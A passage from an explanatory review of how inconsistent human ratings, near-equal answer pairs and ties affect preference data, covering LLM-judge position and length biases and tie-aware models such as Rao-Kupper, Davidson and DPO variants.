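The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated language models' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

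In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. Preference pairs built from those ratings would rank one copy of the reply above an identical copy. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classify the first person's ratings as a non-attitude and the second's as a constructed preference, since the Kanye West answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive.

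The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 inconsistent ratings to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. Non-attitudes therefore account for 57% of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. The researchers distinguished the two largely by content, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of routine content were all non-attitudes follows partly from how they sorted the cases.

The inconsistency among raters in PluriHarms was not random, which is the study's most important result for training. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

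That figure has at least three possible explanations. The removed raters may have answered without having an opinion, or they may have had real but more permissive views about harm. Removing raters also shrinks the panel, which can change the result of a close vote regardless of who is removed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

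Most of these are value judgements in which a person rates one item at a time on a scale. A person who rates a request as very harmful one day and harmless another may be unsure what counts as harm, which is a different problem from failing to see that one answer is slightly better than another. The greeting example is closest to a near-equal pair. Someone with no opinion about greetings would have to choose between two of them on some other basis, just as someone who can't see a difference would.

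### What an "equal" option changes

Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the distribution of answers. An "equal" button would likewise let raters avoid inventing a preference, but they might also use it to skip comparisons they could have decided with more effort.

The lawyers' scoring task gives some indication of how often close outputs tie when the format allows it. Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different levels on each scoring criterion separately and found that about three quarters of these comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level output got more points more often than the lower-level one did. A tie on one criterion only means that both outputs earned the same points for it, so three quarters is not an estimate of how often a lawyer would call two whole outputs equal.

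Adding an "equal" button to the same forced-choice pairs would help explain the 66.9%. If the lawyers either saw the difference correctly or guessed, the button would remove the guesses, and nearly all of the remaining choices would be for the higher-level output. If they had misleading impressions or firmly preferred longer outputs, they would still choose the lower-level output in many of the length-reversed pairs.

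### Agreement and stated strength

Some datasets record how strong a preference is as well as its direction. For MultiPref, 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of texts, with four judgements of each pair, and marked each preference as clear or slight. The strength of a preference could therefore be measured by the rater's own label or by the agreement between the four raters.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested two measures of preference strength, agreement between raters and the raters' own statements, by training reward models to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences. With agreement as the measure, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, than one trained in the usual way, and it reached the usual model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. With the raters' own statements, the gain was only 0.6 points and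 was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people do not judge the strength of their own preferences very accurately, and that an imbalance between "clear" and "slight" labels also limited what the method could learn.

Agreement among four raters is still a crude measure of whether the outputs in any single pair differ in quality. If all four guess, they will be unanimous one time in eight, so some equal pairs will appear to have a clear winner. At a reward gap of 1.0, where each rater picks the better output 73% of the time, all four will agree 29% of the time, so many pairs with a real difference will look contested.

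A shared habit among raters causes a worse problem. If each of the four raters picks the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time, all four will agree on 66% of such pairs. A method that treats agreement as a sign of a strong preference would then give the longer answer a large reward advantage. The improvement on RewardBench 2 suggests that agreement in MultiPref mostly reflects something useful, but it does not rule out a shared preference for length on close pairs.

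### Response time

People tend to take longer to choose when their preference is weak. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option and answers when the balance of evidence reaches a fixed limit on one side. When the preference is weak, the balance moves back and forth with the noise and usually takes longer to reach a limit.

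In the simplest version of the model, with equally distant limits, the chance of choosing an option follows the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. For a reward gap g, the average decision time compared with that for two equal options is

T(g) / T(0) = tanh(g/2) / (g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The ratio is 1 when the gap is zero and falls as the gap grows:

| Reward gap | Preferred option chosen | Average decision time, relative to equal options |
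|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 92% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 73% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 43% |

Response time can distinguish a clear preference from a weak one, but it is nearly useless for distinguishing a weak preference from none. Individual decision times also vary widely around the average, and response times for text include the time needed to read both answers.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids having to assume an exact formula. It uses only the order of the response times, and it can compare each person only with themselves, so that a slow reader does not appear to have weak preferences about everything. Suppose a rater makes one choice quickly and another slowly, and let s₁ and s₂ be the reward gaps between the chosen and the rejected output in the fast and the slow choice. Training maximises

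exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

This rewards the model for making both gaps positive and the faster choice's gap larger. With only one choice, the expression reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

The method worked on artificial data with simulated response times, where it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. It did poorly with the real response times in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be because the workers also had to rate helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and explain their choices, so the recorded times didn't reliably show how long the decision itself took.

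Yang and colleagues found that lawyers preferred the higher-level output in 64.9% of the faster half of evaluations, compared with 70.8% of the slower half. These results also do not support the idea that fast answers come mainly from pairs with an obvious difference, because the faster half should then have had the higher rate. However, the comparison mixes different lawyers and tasks, which ResponseRank is designed to avoid.

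A rater who habitually picks the longer answer can do so at a glance, so a fast choice between two equally good outputs may only mean that one was visibly longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as favouring length may partly explain why the lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs but 4.73 minutes to score one against the criteria.

### From stockings to text

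The stockings study resembles a labelling task in that people had to say which option was best with no difference in quality to guide them. Its result makes it risky to assume that raters guess without bias when two texts are equally good. But it gives little indication of how large the bias would be or what it would favour. The stockings differed only in position, whereas two answers to a prompt differ in many secondary attributes. Each shopper also judged only one set of stockings, while a paid rater may judge hundreds of pairs and develop routines that shoppers had no time to form.

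A direct test would give raters pairs of texts with the same content and record which text they choose. Some pairs would be exact copies, which can reveal only a position bias. If raters chose one side 54% of the time, as the Japanese shoppers did with two rows, the test would need about 530 such pairs to distinguish the bias from an even split by two standard errors. Other pairs would give the same answer with one difference, such as a paragraph in one text and a list in the other, or padding in only one of them.

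Only half of the raters would have an "equal" button. If a rater with the button chose a winner between exact copies, that choice would be a false preference. The other pairs would show whether the button removes the habit or only the guesses. The lawyers' comparisons can't answer this because the lawyers never compared two versions of the same content, and the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms can't because they were not choices between two texts.

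## How language models acting as judges label near-equal pairs

Researchers have run similar tests on LLM judges. They can give a judge the same pair again with no record of its earlier verdicts, so one experiment can collect dozens of verdicts on a single pair.

### The order-swap test

The usual test presents a pair to the judge twice, with the two outputs in opposite orders. There are three main outcomes:

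- The same output wins both times.
- The same position wins both times, so each output wins once.
- The judge answers "tie" both times.

A judge with a tie option can also give a mixed result, with a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

A changed verdict does not prove position bias, because it can also come from chance. Suppose a judge has no tie option, and picks output A with probability p₁ when A comes first and p₂ when A comes second. If the two verdicts are independent,

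P(first position wins twice) = p₁(1 − p₂)

P(second position wins twice) = p₂(1 − p₁)

When a judge sees each pair in both orders, the share of pairs in which the first position wins twice minus the share in which the second position wins twice equals p₁ − p₂, the effect of position. If the judge guesses with equal odds, each share is 25% and the difference is zero. Position bias therefore appears as a difference between the two shares, which a count of changed verdicts alone can't reveal.

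### Similar and identical answers in MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran this test on pairs they expected to be close. MT-Bench is their set of 80 questions for chat models. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, producing 80 pairs of similar answers. They note that even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

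GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2%, and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. When a verdict changed with the order, the judge usually favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of pairs and the second in none. Renaming the assistants in the prompt changed these figures to 11.2% and 28.7%, which suggests that Claude-v1 had partly been choosing whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A".

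The researchers also gave GPT-4 pairs of answers from different models. GPT-4's average scores for three of these models were 7.9 out of 10 (GPT-3.5), 6.4 (Vicuna-13B) and 2.6 (LLaMA-13B), so some pairs are much closer in quality than others.

| Answers that GPT-4 compared | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
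| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Position bias almost vanished when one model was much worse than the other. The table cannot show whether GPT-4 used position only when the quality gap was below a threshold or gave it a fixed weight in every comparison. With 80 questions, the difference between 65.0% and 67.5% is only two pairs.

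When Zheng and colleagues gave the judges two identical answers, the judges always called a tie. Unlike the people who chose between identical stockings, the judges could answer "tie". Exact copies are also easy to recognise. A judge that always calls a tie between copies may still pick a winner between two differently worded answers of equal quality, as the results for the GPT-3.5 pairs suggest.

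A further test changed the length of answers but not their content. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the original ones. A list of five items became a list of ten that covered everything twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. The padded answer is arguably worse because it repeats itself, so Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 did more than use length to break ties.

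### PRIMEAPE

Later studies use newer judges and more languages, and compare the judges' verdicts with human labels that include ties. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, and the researchers paired the answers in every possible way. For each pair, a trained annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Each pair took about 12 minutes.

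Twelve LLM judges compared the same pairs of outputs in both orders. On average, 64.8% of their verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The judges chose whichever output came first both times in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In the remaining 16.0%, they declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

| Judge | Same verdict | First position wins twice | Second position wins twice | Tie in one order only |
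|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 16.0% |

The stronger judges changed their verdicts much less often, and GPT-5 tended to prefer the second answer. The direction of the bias varies between judges, as it does between shoppers. A developer who corrects for a preference for the first answer would make GPT-5's bias worse.

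These percentages cover only the cases in which the judge gave a readable verdict in both orders, 84.5% on average. They include pairs with an obvious winner, so they do not measure how often position decides a near-equal pair. Two ties also count as the same verdict, so a judge can look consistent by answering "tie" on safety in both orders when both texts are harmless. On overall quality alone, 70.3% of verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. The judge chose whichever text came first in 16.4% of cases and whichever came second in 5.4%.

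### When people see a tie and the judge does not

In PRIMEAPE, when the annotator recorded a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Position bias cannot explain this result, because Mikhailov and colleagues averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers.

The 68.7% figure combines all five criteria, and the figure for overall quality alone is 69.5%. Annotators recorded a tie on overall quality in 13.8% of pairs, or about 304. Roughly 171 of these are in English and 67 in Urdu, but only five are in Spanish, five in French and four in Hindi. The average weights every language equally, so the four Hindi pairs count as much as the 171 English ones. The differences between languages are therefore much less certain than the general preference for longer answers.

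A tie from one annotator is also weak evidence that two answers are equal. The judge may have detected a small advantage that the annotator missed, and longer answers may have such advantages more often. Across all pairs, annotators favoured the longer answer on overall quality 67.8% of the time, with ties counted as half, while the judges did so 71.0% of the time. If the judges chose longer answers only because they were better, their preference should weaken on pairs where people saw no difference, but it fell only to 69.5%. This is consistent with choosing by length, although judges that detect finer differences than people could produce the same result.

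The size of the length difference also seems to matter. Judges and annotators favoured the longer answer about equally often on overall quality when the lengths differed by less than 25%. The judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than the annotators did when it was at least twice as long as the other. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did not choose the longer output more often as the difference grew.

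### How often judges answer "tie"

LLM judges use the tie option much less than people do. In PRIMEAPE, 47.7% of the human labels are ties, averaged over languages and criteria. When comparing Yoruba outputs on safety, annotators called 92.5% of pairs a tie, but GPT-4o-mini and two LLaMA models almost always picked a winner, so they agreed with the annotators 6% of the time.

Language models acting as judges tend to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them does not solve the problem. The five judges that matched the human labels best gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. In 57% of those cases, all five preferred the same answer where the annotator had recorded a tie. A developer who treats agreement among judges as evidence of a clear difference would mark these pairs as easy.

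Human tie rates also vary, so they are not a fixed standard. When judging naturalness, annotators called a tie in 95.1% of French pairs and 2.5% of Hindi pairs. The gap probably comes more from how a few annotators understood the question than from the quality of the answers. Instructions can also shift the rate. Zheng and colleagues, for example, told their human raters to use the tie button sparingly.

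Two judges from the same company can disagree about whether a pair of answers is tied. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare answers to 29 tasks. On three of them, GPT-4.1-mini most often called a tie while GPT-4o-mini most often picked a winner. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### Repeating the same judgement

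In the order-swap test, judges usually give one verdict in each order, so the test doesn't show how much of the change between verdicts is due to chance. Yagubyan had each judge compare each pair 50 times, with the answers in random order, and score each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The pairs were meant to be close in quality, with one answer from GPT-4o-mini (average score 9.3) and the other from GPT-4o (9.4).

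On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair, but the rate varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight tasks on which it changed its verdict in more than 20% of repeats. On one reasoning task, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one. The share could exceed half because there were three verdicts to choose from.

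Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates differences that barely exist, since the judges' scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average. But the scores may be too coarse to support this conclusion. When nearly every answer gets a 9 or a 10, the scores can hardly reflect a small difference, and Zheng and colleagues warn that scoring answers one at a time can miss subtle differences that a direct comparison reveals.

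Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 tasks. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers labelled A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own style could explain part of the result. With 29 tasks and two judges from one company, the study is better evidence of how much repeated verdicts can vary than of how large any particular bias is.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority label averages out random variation in the judge's choices, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as choosing the longer answer. On average, 11 repeats were enough for the majority label to match the majority from all 50 repeats with 95% probability, though for the less stable tasks even 50 repeats were not enough.

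### How position produces tied votes

When a judge votes several times, with each output first in half of the votes, a habit of choosing the first answer turns into a tie. Suppose a judge sees no difference in quality and picks the first answer with probability q. If it votes four times, twice in each order, the chance of two votes for each output is

P(2 to 2) = q⁴ + 4q²(1 − q)² + (1 − q)⁴

| Chance of picking the first answer | Chance of a 2-to-2 vote |
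|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 100% |

When a judge compares two answers four times, twice in each order, its votes can tie even if it never answers "tie". A judge that picks at random with equal odds produces a tied vote three times in eight on average, while a judge that always picks the first answer produces one every time.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured votes from two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT. They used 40 pairs from two benchmarks that mark one answer in each pair as correct. Each vote combined two wordings of the prompt, each with the answers in both orders, and every pair received eight votes at each setting.

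Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its output. At temperature 1, a judge that slightly favours the first answer will pick it slightly more often than the second. At temperature 0, the same judge will pick the first answer nearly every time, because it nearly always gives its most probable verdict. Qwen's individual verdicts became far more repeatable at temperature 0, but its share of 2-to-2 votes rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Gemma's share rose only from 6.9% to 7.8%.

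Nearly all of Qwen's tied votes resulted from the position of the answers. Across five datasets, Qwen produced 929 tied votes at temperature 0, and in 905 of them all four verdicts went to whichever answer came first. Feng and colleagues had not planned this count, but they did plan a later experiment, in which a sentence in the prompt favouring the second position moved Qwen's tied votes towards that position. An earlier experiment of this kind had failed to meet the criterion they had set for it.

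The extra ties came almost entirely from pairs on which Qwen had no strong preference. Tied votes rose by 36.8 percentage points where its chances of choosing the correct and the incorrect answer at temperature 1 were within 25 points of each other, but by only 0.7 points where it favoured the correct answer by more than that. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a judge chooses by position when it can barely tell two answers apart. However, one answer in each pair was correct and the other was not, so even the close pairs were nearly equal only in Qwen's judgment.

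Tied votes also depend on the prompt. When Feng and colleagues replaced reworded prompts with prompts that included examples, in a comparison on 152 items, Qwen's tied votes rose from 27.9% to 36.9% and its verdicts depended more on position. In MT-Bench, examples had made GPT-4 more consistent, raising the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%. With GPT-3.5, they moved the bias from the first position to the second. Examples do not seem to reduce position bias consistently, so a developer has to repeat the order-swap test after changing the prompt.

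### Counting changed verdicts as ties

Zheng and colleagues proposed running the judge on both orders of the outputs and declaring a winner only if the same output wins both times. Every other result counts as a tie. This works well against position bias in the labels. A judge that always picks the first answer never produces a winner, and a judge that guesses with even odds produces one only half the time.

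The rule can also discard a real preference. Feng and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the correct answer 60% of the time on average. If position doesn't affect the judge, the correct answer wins 47.5% of four-vote contests and 35% end in a tie. If the judge always picks the correct answer when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, the correct answer wins only 36% of contests and the other 64% end in a tie. The wrong answer never wins in this second case, and breaking the ties with a coin flip would raise the correct answer's share to 68%. Whether the judge with position bias is better or worse than the one without it depends on how ties are handled.

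Length bias survives because the longer answer stays longer when it moves to the other position. Take pairs of equal quality, and suppose that a judge picks the longer answer 68.7% of the time, independently in each order. This borrows the rate from PRIMEAPE but is only an illustration:

| | One verdict per pair | Both orders, changed verdicts count as ties |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 68.7% | 47.2% |
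| Shorter answer wins | 31.3% | 9.8% |
| Tie | none | 43.0% |
| Lead of the longer answer | 37.4 points | 37.4 points |
| Longer answer's share of all wins | 68.7% | 83% |

Counting a pair as a tie when each answer wins once does not change the longer answer's average lead, because the two wins would have cancelled out anyway. If a developer then drops the ties, the longer answer wins 83% of the remaining pairs, up from 68.7%, so the labels are more biased than before. The increase is smaller if the judge's choices are fixed for each pair rather than random. If the judge always picks the longer answer on some pairs and always the shorter on the others, the share stays at 68.7%.

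Swapping the order of the answers also fails to remove other biases that depend on the text. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges often favoured answers from related models. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and model, this preference was 5 to 11 percentage points stronger than among annotators and unrelated judges. Swapping doesn't reduce it because an answer has the same style in either position.

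The rule also gives the same label to different events. A tie may mean that the judge answered "tie" twice, answered "tie" once, twice chose whichever response came first, or changed its verdict by chance. Developers who store both original verdicts can tell most of these cases apart, but they need repeated verdicts to distinguish position bias from chance.

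## Ways to record and model ties

When a rater or a judge finds neither output better, the developer has to decide what goes into the training data. The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, so a developer who uses it has to turn ties into wins and losses or leave them out. The alternative is a model that allows ties.

### Recording a close pair

Under forced choice, every close pair enters the data as a win for one output. Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels are in this form when they are used for training. Processing after rating can also turn ties into wins. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois both call her a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. In the version of UltraFeedback that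 developers commonly use for training, one is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In that version, 12.1% of pairs have equal scores.

Many developers drop close pairs instead. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples from 2024. When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it used only pairs whose chosen answer was labeled "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar answers. The developers of Qwen2 sampled several answers to each prompt and had a reward model pick the best and the worst, so few close pairs arose. Dropping ties can remove a lot of data. In a public set of conversations from Arena, 29.4% of the votes were ties.

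A half-and-half label keeps the tied pair and counts it as half a win for each output:

loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

Here g is the reward gap, and the loss is lowest when g is zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this half-and-half label when people judged two video clips of a simulated agent equally good, and left out pairs that people said they could not compare. Labeling each tie with a fair coin flip instead has the same average effect over many labels, but adds noise.

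Graded labels record how much better the winner is. HelpSteer3, a dataset from 2025, has seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 to +3 (significantly better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have fitted such labels into the Bradley-Terry loss:

- Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A strong preference then needs a larger gap to reach the same loss.
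- The developers of HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by a weight of 3, 2 or 1. A weight of 0 for "equal" would amount to dropping the pair.
- Other developers treated the grade as a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

With the third method, a label of 0.65 pulls the reward gap towards log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, a large gap for an answer that is "negligibly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick all these numbers by intuition, with no account of how a rater arrives at a grade.

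### Rao and Kupper's threshold

In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties. They reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences and will report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold.

Suppose the rater perceives the true reward gap g between outputs A and B plus some random noise, and the noise follows the logistic distribution, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. The rater prefers A if the perceived gap is above ε, prefers B if it is below −ε, and otherwise calls a tie. Then

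P(A preferred) = σ(g − ε)

P(B preferred) = σ(−g − ε)

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. It helps to write the result in terms of strengths, a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B), with θ = exp(ε):

P(A preferred) = a / (a + θb)

P(B preferred) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

When θ is 1, the threshold is zero, so the model gives ties zero probability and reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. LORI also uses the first two formulas for each of its rewards, with an extra parameter for consistency.

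### Davidson's ratio

Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He started from a rule in Luce's theory of choice, that the ratio between the two probabilities of winning should equal the ratio of the strengths:

P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) = a / b

Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning, so that ties are most common when the outputs are well matched. If the three outcomes are in the proportions a, b and ν√(ab), where ν sets how common ties are, dividing by their sum gives

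P(A preferred) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B preferred) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Chen and colleagues write 2ν where these formulas have ν, so their parameter is half as large for the same data.

### What Bradley-Terry learns from the same raters

In this example, output A has strength 4 and output B has strength 1. The true reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, and A would win 80% of the time under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Setting θ = 2 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's makes two equal outputs tie a third of the time in both. The lower half of the table gives the gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns from many labels of this pair.

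| | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Tie | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| B wins | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| Learned gap if the developer drops ties | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Learned gap with half-and-half labels or fair coin flips | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Learned gap if every tie goes to A | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Learned gap if every tie goes to B | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Dropping ties gives the correct quality gap under Davidson's model but overstates it under Rao and Kupper's. In Davidson's model, ties reduce both outputs' wins by the same proportion. If A would win 80% of comparisons without ties and B 20%, ties lower those rates to 57.1% and 14.3%, a loss of 29% each. In Rao and Kupper's model, B loses 44% of its wins and A only 17%, because B has to overcome both its lower quality and the threshold. Dropping the ties therefore makes the gap 29% too large.

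Ties can also arise without any link to quality. Suppose a rater presses "equal" on a quarter of all pairs without reading them, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. Dropping the ties again gives an estimated gap of 1.39, while half-and-half labels give 0.97. How much dropping ties distorts the estimate therefore depends on how the ties arise. Half-and-half labels make the gap too small in all three cases.

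The last two rows assume that raters who must choose settle ties by length. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the learned gap is then 2.08 when the better output is longer and 0.69 when it is shorter, although the difference in quality is the same.

Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties also makes the gaps between outputs slightly inconsistent. Suppose a third output has strength 16. Without the ties, it appears to lead A by 1.79, and A appears to lead B by 1.79. The third output should then lead B by the sum, 3.58, but it appears to lead by only 3.38. No set of single scores fits all three gaps exactly. The mismatch is too small to notice in most datasets, and the order of the outputs stays correct.

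A developer can test which model fits a group of raters better by collecting repeated ratings, with a tie option, on pairs that range from close to very unequal. In Rao and Kupper's model, the probability of a tie is (θ² − 1) times the product of the two win probabilities. In Davidson's, it is ν times the square root of that product, so it falls more slowly as the pair becomes more unequal. For example, with θ = 2, ν = 1 and strengths of 16 and 1, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties in 8% of ratings and Davidson's predicts 19%.

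Both models assume that ties depend only on the reward gap, which is doubtful for real ratings. A separate θ for each annotator could account for differences in how readily people call a tie, such as those between languages in PRIMEAPE. It would not help with pairs like the *Oliver Twist* answers, which are good in different ways.

### Correcting forced choices

Liu and colleagues, who assume that forced choices settle ties by fair coin flips, use Rao and Kupper's model to work out how much a Bradley-Terry model then understates a true gap g. The gap ĝ that it learns is

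ĝ = g + log((2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−g)))

For g = 1.39 and θ = 2, this gives the 1.25 in the table. The error can't exceed log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5. These errors matter because most gaps are small. For example, the ten reward models fitted to HH-RLHF gave 83.6% of its pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94.

Their correction solves this equation for g during training and uses the result to remove the error. They tried it on HH-RLHF with DPO and a very small model, Pythia-160M. Accuracy on test pairs was 53.3% with ordinary DPO, 55.8% with θ = 2, 60.4% with θ = 5 and 59.6% with θ = 10. Ordinary DPO was barely better than guessing here, so the gain of seven points may be weak evidence about stronger models. They then trained the larger Pythia-2.8B with θ = 5. When ties were excluded, its answers beat those of ordinary DPO 55.8%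 of the time according to one LLM judge and 53.7% according to another.

The correction relies on the coin flips being fair. If a habit of picking the longer answer has produced a false gap of 0.41, the correction with θ = 5 increases it to 0.71, as if it were a real preference that had been shrunk.

Liu and colleagues also trained on labelled ties. They had no human-labelled ties, which they name as the main limitation of their study, so they used two language models to judge whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama3-70b marked 847 as ties and Qwen2-72b marked 3,553, more than four times as many.

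They then built training sets with different shares of ties and compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses Rao and Kupper's formula. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties rose, and did best when every pair was a tie. DPO normally starts from a policy identical to the reference model, so every reward gap is zero, which is already the best fit to a tie. Training a tie-aware policy only on ties should therefore leave it unchanged. Its wins over ordinary DPO suggest that training on arbitrary winners does damage, but they do not show that a model learns anything useful from ties.

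### DPO with a tie outcome

Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO, one with Rao and Kupper's model (DPO-RK) and one with Davidson's (DPO-D). Both raise the reward gap when a pair has a winner and push it towards zero when the pair is tied. The researchers chose parameters that make equal outputs tie half the time, which means θ = 3 for DPO-RK.

The first task was translation from Chinese to English. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For ordinary DPO, the higher-scoring translation in a tied pair counted as the winner. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

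The second task was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. The researchers first trained a model with DPO on all the human preference pairs, then counted the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as a tie. They used PairRM, a reward model, to compare the trained models' summaries with 256 written by people.

The table gives the best result for each method. The distance figures are KL divergences, which measure how far training moved the model from its starting point.

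| Training | Translation score (distance) | Summaries preferred to human ones (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 (0) | 37.5% (0) |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% (71) |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13) | 71.5% (54) |

The table omits one translation run that had a higher BLEURT score but produced long, repetitive output. Ordinary DPO with ties also scored lowest on COMET, which was not used to select the pairs. It scored 80.6, compared with 81.3 for clear pairs only and 81.1 for both new versions. On a smaller French-to-English task, the best BLEURT scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

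The new versions reached about the same translation quality as DPO on clear pairs while moving the model less than half as far. The evidence from summaries is weaker. With 256 summaries, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the best summarization results are hard to tell apart.

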